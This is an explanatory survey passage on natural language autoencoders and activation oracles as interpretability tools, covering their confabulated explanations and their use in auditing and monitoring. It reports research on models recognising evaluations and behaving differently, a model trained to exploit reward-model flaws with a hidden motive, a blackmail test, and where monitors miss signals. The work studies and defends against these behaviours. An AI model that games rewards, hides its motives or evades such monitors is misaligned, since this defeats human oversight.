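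When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. But false associations could also recur, because neighbouring activations come from almost the same context.

The reconstructor is a weaker check on whether a claim is true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation should increase the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. It did on average, but the results for single explanations were noisy. Deleting a false claim that was related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim, so a reader who kept every claim that helps reconstruction would keep some false ones.

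These checks cover only claims about the passage. Claims about the model's own thinking, such as that it is planning a rhyme or doubts its user, cannot be compared with any text, and nobody knows how often they are wrong.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the usefulness and accuracy of explanations from NLAs for open models separately. One language-model judge was given only the explanation and had to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates. A second was also given the passage and marked each claim in the explanation as supported, contradicted or unsupported. On the four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the first judge picked the right continuation at least 96.6% of the time, but the second marked between 76% and 93% of the claims as unsupported or contradicted.

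In one example, a passage gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation instead contains the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader can still tell from the explanation that the passage reveals somebody's real name. Two of the invented surnames also resemble Grizzell, which may help the reconstructor.

The three names are errors, but the share of unsupported claims probably overstates how often an NLA is wrong about the model. For example, if an explanation correctly said that a model plans to end the next line with "rabbit", the judge could mark the claim as unsupported because the word is not in the passage yet.

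### Starting from false descriptions

An NLA is first trained on Claude's guesses, so its explanations might just repeat them. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment on this question, in which NLAs first trained on different summaries rebuilt activations about equally well but differed in how plausible their explanations were. The experiment used Anthropic's published code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a fifth of the usual number of documents.

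They first tested irrelevant additions to the summaries. When every summary ended with the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed, the verbalizer learned to copy the sentence, and reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, or about 12% of the run. They then had Claude weave a love of Carthage into the text of the summaries. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations mentioned Carthage. By the end of the run, two in 1,000 did, and neither expressed affection for it; one was about Carthage College.

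In the main experiment, Claude had to write summaries that were related to the passage but false. The summary of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, for example, placed the craft's origin in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. One NLA started from these false summaries and another from ordinary ones. After both NLAs were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 judged their explanations for 1,000 new passages, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the passage.

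| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start came close to the ordinary NLA in reconstruction, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. In the ordinary NLA, reconstruction improved while the share of plausible claims fell by nearly two-thirds. A high FVE is therefore not evidence that the sentences are true.

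#### Why false text can work

Part of the explanation may be that the false summaries still got a few things right. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly, even when told to make every statement false. The textile summary, for instance, gave the last word as "wheat", which was correct. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the ending reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the full version's 0.70. The other paragraphs evidently add little, so training does little to make them accurate.

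False statements can also work as a code. Suppose the verbalizer writes "swan" for every activation from a text about ducks and "crow" for every activation from a text about geese. The reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, so it can learn to turn "swan" back into the duck activation. The loss is then as low as if the verbalizer had written "duck" and "goose".

The argument holds for any one-to-one exchange of texts. Let $\text{AV}(h)$ be the verbalizer's text, and let $\sigma$ replace each text with another. If we change the verbalizer to $\sigma(\text{AV}(h))$ and the reconstructor to $\text{AR}(\sigma^{-1}(z))$, then

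$$\text{AR}\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(\text{AV}(h)))\big) = \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h)),$$

so every reconstruction, and therefore the loss, stays the same. The starting summaries and the penalty for drifting away from them favour the ordinary meanings of words, but the reconstruction loss does not.

This also explains why the sentence about loving Carthage disappeared while the false claims remained. That sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim such as "swan" can help the reconstructor because it varies with the activation.

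Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. For example, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations from Chalnev's version of the method picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that simple linear classifiers were better at extracting known properties from the same activations. Choosing one item out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no facts ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$), and a page of text can supply those while getting much else wrong.

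Paraphrasing would not expose the swan code, since "a large white waterbird" still describes a swan, but a separate reconstructor might. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes an explanation's score under the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer from its score under an independent one. If the independent reconstructor had learned the ordinary meanings of words, it would turn "swan" into the wrong vector, and the error would rise. That reconstructor would still miss falsehoods that barely change the vector.

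The false-start experiment shows that the training objective allows a verbalizer to settle into a false code, but it may exaggerate what usually happens. Lek and colleagues tested released NLAs for four models, and the one for Qwen2.5-7B did worst, with 93% of its claims unsupported or contradicted, compared with 76% for the much larger Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The Opus 4.6 NLA got far more of its thematic claims right, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61. Nobody has repeated the false start on a model of that size, so it is unclear whether a stronger verbalizer would do the same.

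### Rewarding more than the best single guess

Lek and colleagues also retrained ordinary NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose, whereas the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's own study. In the retrained NLAs, the correlation between the FVE and a combined index of both problems was between 0.78 and 0.96, but two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. Changing the reward is a better test of whether it contributes to these problems.

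The ordinary reward has a blind spot. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$, and the verbalizer correctly writes "horizontal". This rules out half of the possibilities, but the two that remain point in opposite directions and average to zero. For a reconstruction $u$ of length 1, the expected error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|(1,0) - u\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|(-1,0) - u\|^2 = 2,$$

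whatever $u$ is. Without any description, the expected error is also 2, so the verbalizer earns nothing for a true and informative word.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose "right". The verbalizer's reward depends on how much its text helps the reconstructor at many levels of noise.

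| Model | NLA | Right continuation chosen | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 97.6% | 83.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 96.6% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| | Flow-NLA | 96.2% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 96.0% | 81.3% |
| | Flow-NLA | 95.4% | 72.8% |

The new reward reduces false and unsupported claims with almost no loss of usefulness, which suggests that the old reward caused some of them. But most claims still lack support. Flow-NLA also rewards text for predicting activations, so false text that works as a code for the activations could earn a high reward there too.

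### Evidence that the text reflects the model

Much of the case for NLAs rests on experiments that change something in the target model or its input. In one of them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to complete as a couplet. At the end of that line, the explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model's next line ended with "rabbit". To test whether this was a plan, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference, $\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$, to the model's activation at the line break:

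$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|} .$$

With a large enough strength $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time it produced a rhyme with "mouse" or "house". Some lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The result is good evidence that "rabbit" in the explanation corresponds to something the model uses. But the experiment tests only the edited words, because whatever the two versions share largely cancels out in $\Delta$. The researchers edited the explanation that mentions the invented white jacket, and the edit still worked.

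An edit that adds "mouse" might just make the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that another experiment avoids. A system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 answered "42" when asked for an odd number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the activations, odd answers became more common than when they added a random vector. The edit contains no odd number, so the effect must have gone through the model's processing of the reward. However, the original "42" behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

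The NLA helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Its explanations mentioned the language well before the model wrote any of it, in one case before the user had mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which the question had been translated but the answer had not, and they later found such examples. Finding them is stronger confirmation than another plausible explanation would be, because the training data do not depend on the NLA.

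#### Does the model know it is being tested?

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for this recognition when the model does not mention it. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as test-aware if any token's explanation referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of transcripts were test-aware by this measure in a test of destructive coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in real conversations.

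Counting a transcript on the strength of one explanation in 50 could produce many false alarms. If each explanation wrongly mentioned a test with probability $q$, and the errors were independent, the share of flagged transcripts would be

$$1 - (1-q)^{50},$$

or 22% for a $q$ of just 0.5%. The rate of under 1% in real conversations implies that $q$ is below about 0.02% there, so random errors of that kind cannot explain the results on the tests.

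No one can observe directly whether the model takes its situation for a test, so the researchers compared conditions in which this should be more or less likely:

- Transcripts from evaluations generally had higher rates than transcripts from real use.
- Adding a vector for "this is a test" to the activations raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- Rewriting the prompts to sound more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations.

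All three results went in the predicted direction, even where the model almost never mentioned a test. Two of them could also have arisen because evaluation prompts look different from ordinary requests, and realistic rewriting reduces that difference. A verbalizer that recognised an exam question from the activation could write "evaluation" whether or not the target model had concluded that it was being evaluated. In the third, adding the vector doesn't change the prompt, but it puts the signal into the activations that the verbalizer reads. This shows that the verbalizer can detect the signal, but not that the signal occurs naturally.

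The method also missed cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, yet the explanations for tokens right next to these statements did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the rates as useful for comparing conditions, not as estimates of how often the model recognises a test.

#### Finding a hidden motive

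The auditing task used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had learned about the flaws from documents about an invented Oxford study, and it exploited them through habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind these habits.

According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had an NLA, and in under 3% when they didn't, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA sometimes named the Oxford study, although the texts used to train the NLA never mentioned that study. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same texts had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

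The gain is large in relative terms, but the agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time, and they did not find significantly more of the odd habits. An NLA at a later layer did not reveal the idea of exploiting reward models. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered model, so it had the Oxford study in its own weights and might have recalled it when an activation suggested chocolate, rather than finding the study in the activation. The clue would still be useful to an auditor, but the explanation would be wrong about what the target was representing at that moment.

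### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

The same doubt applies to activation oracles, which are language models that answer a researcher's questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a model on questions and answers about activations. They also tested Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a copy of the model without training it further, but they did not test NLAs.

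Li and colleagues use "privileged information" to mean information that one can learn from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, but no activations. They also trained a model to guess the input text from the activations, then had the ordinary copy answer the question from that guess. The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B.

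| Question | LIT, from activations | From the text | From the reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

On average, LIT does no better than a model given the text, and Patchscopes does much worse (0.38 compared with 0.64). A verbalizer could therefore answer these questions by detecting from the activations that the text is about Japan and then supplying the currency from its own training. The results do not prove that LIT works this way, but they make the questions unsuitable for showing that it extracts knowledge from the target model.

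Li and colleagues then trained the target on biographies of invented people, which gave it knowledge the verbalizer did not have, such as each person's country of origin and favourite food. When the countries matched what the names suggested, LIT got 72% of them right. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new target on them, LIT got 3% right. Its answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones the new target had learned, so the verbalizer seems to have guessed from the names.

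In a third version, the names and the facts were both invented words, and neither method got any answers right. The test is harsh because a verbalizer would have to produce words it had never seen. The facts may also have been hard to find in the activations. In a related experiment with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

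Two further experiments give stronger evidence. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the invented people in both, but only one used a target that had also learned about them. Averaged over the six questions, LIT scored 0.24 with that target and 0.27 with the other. Lucky guesses from a short list of answers may account for part of both scores. But if LIT had been reading the facts from the target, it should have scored lower with the one that had not learned them.

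These experiments used models with about eight billion parameters, and training for reconstruction might make a verbalizer depend more on the activation. The problem could still be harder to detect in an NLA, because its verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and so has almost the same knowledge. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looks for knowledge that a model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Li and colleagues' comparison would be useful there too, since a verbalizer that could recover enough of the essay might guess the language itself.

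Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned their verbalizer into an activation oracle by training it on questions and answers. It did better than an oracle that hadn't first been trained to describe activations, but a simpler first step, training the model to reproduce the words before an activation, often worked as well. Rewording a question could change the scores by about ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a confident answer about memorable brand names. The question itself can also lead an oracle to invent an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model believes its user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without finding anything about Russia in the activation, whereas an NLA that mentions Russia wasn't given that hint.

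### Use in monitoring

In May 2026, Anthropic advised reading explanations for their themes and confirming important findings by other methods. It also considered NLAs too computationally demanding for large-scale monitoring during training, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation.

By December, Anthropic was running production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that such tools are increasingly needed because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. But Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
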